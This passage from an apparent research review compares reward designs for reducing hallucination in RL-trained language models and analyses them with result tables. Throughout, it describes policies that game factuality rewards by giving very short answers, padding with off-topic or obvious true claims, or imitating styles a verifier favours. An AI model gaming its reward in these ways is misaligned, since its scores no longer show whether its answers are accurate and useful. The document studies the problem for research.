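Tong Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt. They tested long answers on biographies and on WildHallucinations, a set of prompts about often obscure entities. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the percentage of claims that GPT-4.1-mini judged unsupported by retrieved documents, so the test was stricter than the training reward and used a different verifier. They tested short questions with PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hallucination rate for short questions is the percentage answered wrongly. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers to everyday requests with a reference model's answers. The last column averages AlpacaEval and nine other tests of general ability.

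| Training of Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Copying the most factual answers | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on factuality pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, general quality judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
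| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR and VeriScore reduced errors in long answers by similar amounts. They were nearly equal on WildHallucinations (29.2 and 29.5), and Binary RAR's advantage came from biographies (45.8 against 51.7). Their AlpacaEval scores differed much more, though the gap was smaller for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 41.7 to 38.4 with VeriScore and rose to 43.0 with Binary RAR.

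The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). The model mostly dropped false claims, which fell from about 21 per biography to 5. This is the best evidence that the reward did more than make the model say less. Even so, more than a third of the claims in an average biography were still unsupported, so a reader could not rely on it.

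On short questions, the trained model improved by abstaining. It declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. When prompted to guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

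The ability scores are stable partly because of when training stopped. Tong Chen and colleagues had a rule of stopping at a 10% loss, measured on the same tests they report. The VeriScore run ended after 1,000 steps, about half the usual number, but the model they report had still lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

### Which parts of the design matter

Binary RAR can be gamed too. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.001, the model learned to write very short answers, which contain little that a document could contradict, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. With β tripled to 0.003, it kept writing informative answers. Tong Chen and colleagues don't say which model they used in this test. It was probably the smaller one, since their main run on the larger one used 0.001. If it was the larger one, the main results come from the setting that failed, and early stopping probably prevented the same failure there.

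They also tried three variations on the reward, and the policy exploited each of them:

- **VeriScore with a threshold** pays 1 if at least half of the claims pass and 0 otherwise. It remained sensitive to writing style, and general quality fell.
- **Conflict-only VeriScore** pays the share of claims that no document contradicts. The model added correct statements that were less relevant to the question.
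- **A rating from 0 to 10** uses the same verifier on the whole answer. The model learned the styles that the verifier preferred.

Tong Chen and colleagues conclude that Binary RAR works because it judges the answer as a whole and gives no partial credit. The variations support this only in part. The threshold version failed even though it has just two values, so a binary score alone is not enough. But that version can still give a half-false answer a score of 1, and the comparison didn't include VeriScore with every claim required to pass. The rating version doesn't give credit for each true claim. Instead, the verifier rates its confidence that the answer contains no error, and a model can raise that confidence by sounding cautious or familiar.

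As described, the VeriScore baseline also lacks the usual reward terms for detail and relevance, and includes only claim extraction, retrieval and verification. Tong Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on it drifted toward irrelevant facts and obvious generalities. The three-part reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues includes those terms to prevent this, as the next section explains, so the comparison doesn't test that reward.

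### Does partial credit invite reward hacking?

*Only Say What You Know* does test it. Its team trained five models with the three-part reward and with Binary RAR, as baselines for its own method, and found no clear advantage for Binary RAR. The two rewards' average F1 scores differed by at most 0.7 points on every model. On the three Qwen3 models, neither reward moved F1 by more than 1.7 points from its starting value. On biographies, the precision of Qwen3-8B fell from 30.7 to 29.7 with the three-part reward and to 29.6 with Binary RAR, whereas Tong Chen and colleagues saw the supported share of claims more than double. The team used a different verifier, though, and may have tuned its baselines less carefully than its own method.

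Ning Li and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly, using the same verdicts for an all-or-nothing reward and a share-of-claims reward. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the share-of-claims reward produced more error-free answers in five and more answers with as many claims as before in seven. This is evidence against the idea that partial credit is the cause of hacking. However, the setting favours partial credit in one respect, because the objective they give for GRPO has no KL penalty, and a weak penalty led to very short answers with Binary RAR.

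Results from other fields are divided. *Physics-R1* (2026), which trained a model on physics problems, recommends a binary reward. When every answer in a group was wrong, its five-part reward ranked them by features such as formatting, which a model can improve without solving the problem. But in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, the binary reward left agents worse than before training in four of five runs, while a graded reward improved them. A version with only three levels kept 96% of the graded reward's advantage over the binary one, so the benefit came from having some signal in groups where every attempt failed. Partial credit seems to do harm when the model can earn it without getting closer to the goal, as it can if it gets credit for supported claims on any topic.

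A direct test would train copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same verifier, evidence and rule for what counts as an error, and change only whether the reward averages the verdicts or requires every claim to pass. Both rewards would need the same terms for detail and relevance. Each would also need its own search for a KL weight, because a value strong enough for one may be too weak for the other. The test would have to repeat runs with different random seeds, stop them by a rule that doesn't use the reported benchmarks, and score the results with a verifier not used in training. It would also have to count correct claims as well as precision, so that a model couldn't score better just by making fewer claims. None of the comparisons above meets all of these conditions.

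## Short, vague and off-topic answers under precision rewards

A policy trained only on factual precision can score well by saying little, stating the obvious or changing the subject, because precision doesn't measure how many claims an answer makes, how informative they are or whether they address the question.

### Which claims raise precision

If an answer has T claims, S of them supported, and the model adds one more that the verifier supports with probability q, the expected precision becomes (S + q) / (T + 1). This is higher than the original precision, S / T, only when the new claim is more likely to pass than the average claim already in the answer (q > S / T). By the same rule, deleting a claim that is less likely to pass than the average raises expected precision.

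Answer A in the lawyer example has 14 supported claims out of 20, a precision of 0.70. Suppose the model could add the name of his law school, with a 60% chance of being right. A reader might well want that detail, perhaps with a warning, but adding it would lower the expected precision. Answer B, with its three true claims, is the kind of answer that remains after many claims have been deleted. Its precision is 1.00, so another claim can't raise the score and could lower it.

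Long answers also have more chances to include an error. Xilun Chen and colleagues note that a model can produce one correct fact much more easily than 50 correct facts, yet both answers have perfect precision.

The safest claims are often the least informative. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a biography of Joe Biden could repeat "Biden is a human" ten times and earn a perfect score. They also prompted a language model to say something obviously true about the French footballer Adil Rami and then repeat it in other words. It wrote that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league. Models trained to write like this easily reached precision above 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge.

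Jiang and colleagues produced these answers on purpose, so their result shows that the weakness exists but not that ordinary factuality training leads models to exploit it. Tong Chen and colleagues saw their VeriScore-trained model drift toward obvious generalities, which is some evidence that it does, but they illustrate the drift with sample answers and did not count how often it happened.

### The Leon Wildes answer and the three-part reward

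In the answer about Leon Wildes, on which answer C is based, the policy changes the subject. Without its long series of correct facts about immigration law, the answer would have been an honest admission of ignorance with one supported claim. Those facts gave it high precision and a high detail level, so a reward for detail would have made the problem worse. Xilun Chen and colleagues also imagine a model that recites the same Wikipedia article for every question. It would be useless but score very well on both measures.

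Their three-part reward adds a term for detail and a term for relevance to precision:

r = S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · J

S is again the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a language model acting as judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance affect the reward. An output that doesn't separate its reasoning from its final answer in the required format gets a reward of −1. The verifier checks only the final answer, so false statements in the reasoning aren't penalized.

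The first term is a smoothed precision. The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also favours longer answers, as Amatya and colleagues point out. An answer with one supported claim out of one scores 0.50, three out of three scores 0.75, ten out of ten scores 0.91 and fifty out of fifty scores 0.98. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of passing is higher than the answer's current smoothed score. Answer B, at 0.75, gains from adding a claim that is 80% likely to pass, whereas plain precision would discourage it.

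The second term grows more slowly as the number of supported claims rises. Going from 3 supported claims to 14 raises the logarithm by 1.32, while going from 14 to 25 raises it by only 0.55.

The table applies the reward to the three answers about the lawyer. It assumes that the judge prefers only answer A to the reference, because B says little and C is mostly off-topic.

| Reward | Answer A (14 of 20 supported) | Answer B (3 of 3) | Answer C (20 of 20, mostly off topic) |
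|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed precision | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| With detail, λ = 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| With detail, λ = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| With relevance, μ = 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| With both, λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Smoothing narrows the gap between A, the biography, and B, the three-claim answer, but B still scores higher. A detail weight of 0.01 doesn't change the order. A ties B at a weight of about 0.06 and leads by 0.94 to 0.89 at 0.1. But C has even more supported claims than A, so raising the detail weight also widens C's lead over A. A relevance bonus of 0.1 lifts A above B, but lifting A above C would take a bonus of about 0.29.

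### What each term did in training

Xilun Chen and colleagues tested the reward terms on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned it on the most precise of ten sampled responses to each of about 3,000 questions, then ran GRPO with different versions of the reward. The results are averages over six sets of fact-seeking prompts, which include biographies, everyday requests and questions chosen for their difficulty. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so the original model scores 50 by definition.

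| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
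| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

In the precision-only run, the average answer went from 45.6 claims to 40.1, but it contained 6.5 more supported claims and 12 fewer unsupported ones. The initial fine-tuning had already reduced supported claims to 17.5, so reinforcement learning added a good deal of detail. This result contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that training on factuality alone makes answers much shorter and less detailed. In the main run, which rewarded both precision and relevance, answers grew sharply longer early in training and then levelled off.

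The win rate fell to 43.5%. Adding the detail term, which should have protected the answers, lowered it further to 36.9%, the lowest in the table. Meanwhile, precision rose to 74.5% and supported claims to 38.3. Xilun Chen and colleagues examined these answers and found that the model was adding correct but general statements that were less relevant to the question. F1 at K, computed from the table's averages, would rank this model first for any K up to about 40.

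A model can raise smoothed precision in more than one way, which may explain why answers did not shrink. Deleting one of the six false claims in answer A raises its score from 0.67 to 0.70, adding a true claim on any topic raises it to 0.68, and replacing a false claim with a true one raises it to 0.71. Cutting and padding give similar scores, and training reinforces whichever kinds of answer the policy already samples. Many of the training questions asked for explanations, such as how anti-reflective coatings work, which are easy to fill with general truths. The instructions used to write the fine-tuning examples also asked for as many specific details as possible. Both probably steered the model toward padding, and a model that started with shorter answers might have learned to cut instead. Binary RAR, for example, led to very short answers under a weak KL penalty.

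The relevance term repaired most of the damage. Compared with rewarding precision alone, it raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points and detail by only one supported claim. Some of this gain is built in, because the bonus and the win rate both come from a language model that compares the answer with one from the original model. But the small Llama model judged answers in training and GPT-4o judged them in evaluation, so the policy did more than learn one judge's preferences.

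A win rate also measures overall preference, not relevance. The researchers concluded from their own reading of the answers that irrelevant facts caused the low win rates, and no human raters checked this. The average also combines different win rates across prompt sets. The model trained on precision and relevance won 65.2% of the time on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions about particular things, but 47.1% on the hardest prompts of Factory, where the strongest models of 2025 had a precision of only about 40%.

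### Length matching in offline training

Short answers are a more persistent problem in offline training on preference pairs. Removing false claims shortens an answer, so the more precise answer in a pair tends to be the shorter one. A model trained with DPO can then fit the pairs by learning to write less.

To prevent this, Xilun Chen and colleagues matched the lengths of the two answers when they built pairs for a DPO baseline. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and compared all possible pairs. From these they chose the pair with the largest gap in precision, on two conditions:

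- The gap in precision had to be greater than 0.1.
- The lengths had to satisfy |1 − l_c / l_r| ≤ 0.1, where l_c is the length of the preferred response and l_r that of the rejected one.

If the rejected response has 400 words, for example, the preferred one must have between 360 and 440. They dropped prompts with no such pair and kept about 3,700 pairs from roughly 4,000 prompts. Tong Chen and colleagues set a similar 10% limit for their DPO baseline.

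Training can also favor long answers, because human raters often prefer them. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a length regularization term to the training objective and leaves the preference pairs unchanged. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), whose pairs had no length limit, notes that short responses can inflate precision scores. Balancing the lengths increased the number of claims in its models' answers.

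Length matching doesn't account for relevance. If length is roughly proportional to the number of claims, the rule excludes a pair in which answer B is preferred to answer A, because one is several times longer than the other. But it allows a pair in which answer C is preferred to answer A, which teaches the model to change the subject, because both answers have 20 claims and their precision differs by 0.30.

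The results fit this account. The DPO model reached 67.8% precision with 25.7 supported claims, more than the original model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The main GRPO model had almost the same precision and a win rate 16.6 points higher. Xilun Chen and colleagues credit both online training and the fuller reward for the difference, and the ablation suggests that the reward mattered more. GRPO with precision alone, the closer match to the DPO signal, had a win rate of 43.5%, so online training accounts for about a third of the gap and the relevance term for the rest.

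To match their pairs on quality, Lin and colleagues scored how well each response followed the instruction, from 1 to 5, and discarded factuality pairs whose scores differed by more than half a point. A rule like this would probably reject a pair that prefers answer C, provided C scored low for ignoring the question.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different kinds of pairs. The win rates in the table compare each model's answers to everyday requests with those of the model trained only on instruction-following pairs.

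| Training pairs | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Average biography length | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | 21.1 | 26.8 | 1,221 | 27.1 |
| Instruction following only | 24.6 | 35.0 | 1,494 | 50.0 |
| Factuality only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 1,166 | 40.8 |
| Both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 1,395 | 51.7 |

Training on factuality pairs alone made biographies about 5% shorter than after supervised fine-tuning and removed both correct and false facts. Training on instruction-following pairs alone made them 22% longer and added more false facts than correct ones. Training on both kept most of the correct facts that the instruction-following pairs added and had the highest win rate. The relevance term had a similar effect for GRPO.

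Factuality training tends to shorten answers, but not always. Tian and colleagues found that their early offline method cut errors with at most a slight loss of correct information, and in some cases a gain. Shorter answers can also be better. When Lin and colleagues asked for a biography of the actress Marianne McAndrew, the model trained only to follow instructions wrote a detailed account with many errors, while the model also trained for factuality wrote a relatively short one. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, all the models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies. A reward that penalized every short answer would discourage models from writing less about lesser-known people.

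### What the relevance judge can and cannot catch

The judge in the three-part reward is the original, untrained model. Its prompt instructs it to write its own response to the question first, and then to give a single verdict on whether that response or the policy's answer follows the user's instructions better. This avoids running a second model to write the reference answers, and it gives a direct signal if training has made the answers less helpful than before. The comparison can catch evasive or off-topic answers, such as the one about Leon Wildes, because even a weak attempt to describe the man is more useful than an essay on immigration law.

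The judge is prompted not to verify facts, so it can't catch falsehoods. That makes sense because VeriScore already checks them, but it can reward invention. Only 25.9% of the claims in the original model's biographies were supported. That model's answer about an obscure lawyer may well be a confident biography full of made-up details, and an honest answer with three true claims could easily lose to it. Answer A, with six false claims, has a better chance of winning the bonus, and only the precision term counts against it.

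Tong Chen and colleagues observed a similar bias in a judge that rated the general quality of answers from 0 to 10. When they corrected the factual error in one answer, its rating rose by only 0.1, so the judge seemed to give more weight to coverage than to correctness. The policy trained on this judge's ratings alone made more false claims in long answers than it had before training. A much larger relevance weight would therefore risk increasing false claims.

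A single verdict on the whole answer also lets the model raise its reward by adding filler claims. With the bonus, answer A earns 0.77. If the model adds 20 true claims about immigration law, smoothed precision rises to 34/41, or 0.83. The padded answer earns 0.93 if the judge still prefers it to the reference and 0.83 if it doesn't, so its reward rises either way. Nine filler claims are enough to make up for losing the bonus.

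Padding a longer and more accurate answer is harder. The average answer from the model trained on precision and relevance had 29 supported claims out of about 40, and it would need about 22 filler claims to offset the bonus. The relevance term is therefore weakest on subjects the model knows little about, because it can make few true claims about them. Such cases were probably a minority in the tests, since the main model won 59.8% of comparisons on biographies. Amatya and colleagues still found filler claims when they retrained a model with this reward, as a later section describes.

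The bonus also has no effect when the judge gives every answer in a group the same verdict, which can easily happen with the four answers per prompt used in these experiments. If all four answers to a question about an obscure lawyer drift off topic, none gets the bonus, and the advantages depend only on precision and detail. The update then favours the off-topic answer with the most supported claims and the fewest errors.

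### Choosing between detail and pertinence

With the relevance weight fixed at 0.1, raising the detail weight from 0 to 0.01 and then to 0.1 increased supported claims from 29.0 to 32.8 and then to 44.2. The win rate fell from 54.4% to 51.8% and then to 45.7%, while precision dropped by only about a point overall. In these runs, adding detail made answers less relevant but only slightly less accurate.

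Under the formula, a larger detail weight should also encourage riskier claims. In answer A, an extra claim is worth adding if its chance of passing is at least 67% when λ is 0, and at least 58% when λ is 0.1. But answers had about 21 more claims in the run with λ at 0.1 than in the run with λ at 0, and 71% of the added claims had support, roughly the same share as in the rest of the answer. The model seems to have added safe claims rather than riskier ones.

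The logarithm may explain why the higher weight hurt the win rate. At λ = 0.1, an answer that goes from 14 supported claims to 40 gains 0.1 from the detail term, enough to offset losing the judge's bonus. At λ = 0.01, the same increase adds only 0.01, and no answer of realistic length could offset that loss through detail alone.

Xilun Chen and colleagues consider both λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 reasonable, depending on whether a designer prefers accurate answers that stick to the question or more detailed ones that sometimes include related information. Their main results and released configuration use λ = 0. The best-known results of the three-part reward therefore use only two of its terms, and only smoothing still encourages detail.

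The balance also depends on the model. *Only Say What You Know* trained five models with a three-part reward that used plain rather than smoothed precision. On Llama-3.1-8B, recall at K rose from 67.7% to 80.6%, but precision barely moved, from 62.9% to 63.0%. On Factory's hardest prompts, recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4% while precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. The two smallest Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, changed little on either measure, losing between one and two points of recall. None of the five models became much less detailed, so the terms for detail and relevance seem to prevent very short answers. But the evaluation counted supported claims without checking whether they addressed the question, so the extra claims in Llama's answers may have been useful facts or filler.

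Adjusting the weights can't control whether a model adds facts about Leon Wildes or facts about immigration law. The detail term rewards any supported claim equally, and the judge only compares whole answers. A designer who wants more facts about Wildes needs a reward that depends on what the claims are about.

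## Rewarding the facts that a good answer should contain

Recall at K and the detail term of the three-part reward favor answers with more supported claims, on the assumption that these tell the reader more of what they need. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) tested this assumption in *Beyond Precision*. For each prompt, they retrieved documents, extracted facts that an answer could be expected to include, and had a language model judge which of them the answer stated. The average LongFact prompt had 7.4 of these facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 60 claims per answer and covered 44.4% of the facts, with a precision of 28.6%. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 38 claims and covered 42.6%, with a precision of 38.6%. On LongForm, another set of writing prompts, Gemini wrote about 50% more claims than Llama-3.1-70B and covered slightly fewer facts. These models differ in more than length, so the comparison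 doesn't isolate the effect of adding claims, but it shows that a high count doesn't guarantee coverage.

A reward can score an answer's content by comparing it with a list of expected facts or by giving the answer's own claims unequal weight.

### A checklist of what the model already knows

KLCF, the method that Li and colleagues at Baidu present in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, uses a list of expected facts. The list for each question comes from the model itself, before reinforcement learning starts:

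1. The base model, which has had no training beyond predicting text, answers the question eight times at a setting that makes the answers vary.
2. A second model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. Qwen2.5-72B compares each claim with ten passages from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia and marks it supported, refuted or undecided.
4. A language model takes the supported claims and removes duplicates and unimportant items.

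For the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, this reduces 38 supported claims per question to a checklist of 11. The supported and refuted claims are also training data for a truthfulness model, which gives a claim c a score s(c) between 0 and 1 without searching for evidence. It classified 83% of 3,000 test claims correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

During reinforcement learning, a verifier marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With N_c, N_x and N_m as the three counts, the reward has these factual parts:

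- R_recall = N_c / (N_c + N_x + N_m)
- R_precision = N_c / (N_c + N_x)
- R_truth = the average of s(c) over all claims in the answer

The full reward is

R = κ · R_recall + γ · R_precision + μ · R_truth + 0.1 · R_quality + R_length + R_format

The weights κ, γ and μ add up to 1, and Li and colleagues got their best balance with ¼, ¼ and ½. R_quality comes from a general reward model. R_length is 0 for answers of up to 850 tokens and falls to −1 at 2,048. R_format is −1 if the output doesn't separate reasoning from answer.

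Suppose the checklist for the little-known lawyer has ten items. Answer A, the full biography, gets six right, contradicts two and misses two. Answer B states three, and answer C, the essay on immigration law, states two. Assume the truthfulness model scores every true claim 1 and every false claim 0.

| | Checklist recall | Checklist precision | Truthfulness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
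| Answer A | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Answer B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Answer C | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Answer C had the highest F1 at 20 but now scores below B, because its 18 claims about the law match nothing on the list. Both still score higher than the biography, since avoiding errors counts for three quarters of the score. The length of the list also varies with how many facts the base model can reliably state about the subject, so there is no constant K to choose. If it could reliably state only three facts about this lawyer, the list would have three items, and answer B would earn full marks for stating them.

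Filler can still raise the reward, though, because R_truth, like factual precision, is an average over all claims. If answer A adds 20 true claims about immigration law, its truthfulness rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and its reward by 0.075, as much as the recall term gives for three checklist items. Li and colleagues did not count off-topic claims, so it is unknown whether their policy learned to add them. Their sample answer about the human rights lawyer Amal Clooney gives some reason to check. After training, it grew much longer and gained specific details, but also general statements, such as that she "often speaks at international forums".

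### What KLCF gained, and what happens without each part

Li and colleagues trained two versions of the 14-billion-parameter model. One started from the base model and the other from a copy trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The win rate is the percentage of LongFact prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Starting model and reward | FActScore | Recall at 64, LongFact | Precision, LongFact | Win rate, LongFact |
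|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 46.8 | 61.4 | 68.5 | – |
| Base model, FActScore | 54.8 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 54.7 |
| Base model, KLCF | 61.2 | 77.6 | 70.4 | 94.6 |
| R1 copy, no training | 48.7 | 40.3 | 76.0 | – |
| R1 copy, FActScore | 57.6 | 40.6 | 78.0 | 29.6 |
| R1 copy, FActScore and number of claims | 53.9 | 65.2 | 75.7 | 70.3 |
| R1 copy, KLCF | 55.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 | 79.3 |

The closest test of rewarding the content of claims rather than their number compares KLCF with a run that rewarded FActScore together with the number of claims. KLCF beat that run by 1.6 points in recall and 2.6 in precision on LongFact, but had a slightly lower F1 on Factory's hard prompts. These measures can't reflect a better choice of facts, but win rates can, and KLCF's lead in win rate was nine points on LongFact and five on Factory. More direct evidence comes from the run that started from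 the base model, where checklist recall rose from about 0.4 to 0.75 during training.

The test scores are not fully independent of the reward, because Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B and the July 2025 Wikipedia copy both to produce the labels for the truthfulness model and to compute FActScore. The reward may therefore have trained the policy to share some of that judge's biases.

Li and colleagues also varied the weights, starting from the base model. LongWiki consists of questions generated from Wikipedia articles.

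| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | FActScore | Recall at 32, LongWiki | Precision, LongWiki | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8 | 66.1 | 43.5 | – | – |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 48.8 | 67.8 | 42.4 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 61.2 | 68.1 | 55.2 | 94.6 | 65.5 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 69.5 | 43.4 | 67.9 | 49.2 | 22.9 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6 | 36.9 | 72.4 | 36.8 | 15.3 |

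Without the truthfulness model, the policy's accuracy barely improved, and its precision on LongWiki fell below the untrained model's. A checklist penalizes only errors that contradict its items, so the policy can make false claims on other matters without penalty. Win rates hide this exploit. The least accurate of the trained models won most often, which suggests that GPT-4.1 preferred fuller answers whether or not they were true. Without checklist recall, the policy wrote much less, and recall on LongWiki fell by more than 20 points. No run removed checklist precision alone, so its contribution is unclear.

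The checklist also makes training faster. Scoring an answer needed no searches and took 2 seconds when the calls ran in parallel, compared with about 11 seconds for FActScore or VeriScore with models of the same size. In training, computing the reward took 127 seconds per step instead of 1,056. The preparation took about 20 hours on four GPUs, but a run of 100 steps saves more time than that.

The recall term never rewards a fact the base model didn't state in one of its eight attempts. The truthfulness model has the same limit, because it learned from claims by that base model. Li and colleagues chose this so that the model would express what it knows rather than learn new facts, but they concede that this could reinforce gaps in the model's knowledge. They didn't measure how many true claims the policy lost as a result.

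Indirect evidence suggests that the checklists are incomplete. In one variant, the truthfulness model scored only claims that were not on the checklist. F1 on LongFact fell from 0.733 to 0.714, and the win rate on Factory fell from 65.5% to 56.2%. Li and colleagues attribute these drops to facts that the checklists missed, which the noisier truthfulness model judged instead, but they did not test this explanation.

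### A checklist drawn from retrieved pages

Web pages can supply facts that the model doesn't know. RioRAG, the method of Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, trains a model that reads retrieved pages before it answers. Wang and colleagues took 10,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, and discarded the human answers. For each question, a language model reads the retrieved pages one at a time and lists the key points of each. A second step merges the lists and drops irrelevant points. The score s is the share of the remaining points that the answer covers, and long answers lose part of it:

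r = s · exp[ −k · ((l − l₀) / τ)ᵐ ] if l > l₀, and r = s otherwise

Here l is the length of the final answer, and l₀ is the longest it can be without a penalty. The constants k, τ and m set how fast the reward falls beyond l₀.

The table gives fact recall on LongFact. Wang and colleagues define fact recall as the facts in the model's answer relative to those in a reference answer.

| Method | Fact recall (%) |
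|---|---|
| Prompting with the pages, no training | 49.6 |
| DPO | 62.8 |
| RioRAG | 72.8 |
| RioRAG without the length penalty | 56.2 |
| RioRAG, checklist made from full pages in one step | 37.0 |
| GRPO with an overall rating by a 32-billion-parameter model | 54.7 |

The quality of the checklist matters a great deal. When the model had to extract it from the full text of all the pages at once, the trained policy performed worse than simple prompting.

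Wang and colleagues measured how a policy exploits the reward by writing longer answers. A longer answer can cover another point, and it loses nothing for sentences that cover none. Without the penalty, answers grew overly long while the score hardly changed. They call this reward hacking, though the added length earned little extra reward. With the penalty, answers first lengthened and then shrank while the reward held steady.

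RioRAG's reward has no term for false claims, so an invented sentence is penalized only for its length. The policy doesn't seem to have exploited this. On RAGChecker, a benchmark for answers written from retrieved documents, its rate of incorrect claims that no page supported was 20.9%, against 27.8% for DPO and 37.0% for prompting. The pages probably helped by giving the model true information to write. KLCF's run without a truthfulness model shows what can happen when a model answers from memory instead.

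Two other risks are still theoretical. Nobody checks whether the key points are true, so the model can earn credit for repeating an error from a web page. The checklist also comes from the same pages that the model reads, so the model can easily cover it by copying them. The policy in the Fine-Grained RLHF experiment did copy from its passages when trained without the relevance reward, but Wang and colleagues did not report how much text their policy copied.

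### Ranking the expected facts

KLCF and RioRAG give every checklist item the same credit. A policy can therefore earn as much from the lawyer's college as from the case that made him known. Jafari and colleagues instead have a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, its importance to the topic (s). The weight of a fact is

w = α · (r − 1)/4 + β · (s − 1)/4

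and the weighted recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of all of them. With α and β at 1, a fact rated 5 on both has a weight of 2, and a fact rated 3 for relevance and 2 for salience has a weight of 0.75. If these two make up the list, an answer with only the first has a plain recall of 0.50 and a weighted recall of 0.73.

The six models they tested covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full, unweighted set. But coverage of the full set was very low in places, between 3% and 11% on biographies, which had about 11 facts each. The extraction prompt may be part of the cause, because it requests "something unusual about the topic" and so favours facts that a good short biography could leave out. The evidence used to check claims was also thin, with only 8.0% of the claims in Llama-3.1-8B's biographies counted as supported. That is less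 than a third of the share that Xilun Chen and colleagues found when they searched for each claim separately.

Jafari and colleagues used the measure only to evaluate finished models. As a training reward, it would have the clear advantage that the policy couldn't influence the weights, because the judge rates the facts before it sees an answer. With coverage near 5%, however, most answers in a group would get almost the same score, so GRPO would have little signal to learn from. A policy could also learn to recite the two or three most prominent facts and ignore the rest. Both problems are conjectures until someone trains a model on the measure.

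### Choosing which of the answer's claims count

Core, the method of Jiang and colleagues, needs no list of expected facts. It takes the claims that FActScore or a similar tool extracts and keeps only those that are distinct and informative, so that factual precision covers only these. The choice is an optimization problem:

maximize Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if claim i stays and 0 if it goes,

on the condition that no claim in the selection implies another. A further condition requires a minimum share of the chosen claims to follow from the text they came from. The weight of a claim c is

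w(c) = the smallest value of −log P(c | h) over all h in H

where H is a set of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X breathes", and a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another estimates the probability. A claim that is 99% likely given "X is a person" has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 2% likely has a weight of 3.9. In practice, Core subtracts a small constant, so that the most obvious claims get a negative weight and drop out.

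This also blocks a trick for questions the model can't answer. If an answer states both that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, one claim is right, so ordinary precision is 50%. Core instead selects the combined claim that it landed both ways, because that is less probable than either claim alone, and the answer scores 0.

Jiang and colleagues tested Core on versions of Mistral-7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2 that they had trained to write obvious or repeated facts. The table shows FActScore precision with and without Core.

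| Biographies by | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4 | 5.4 |

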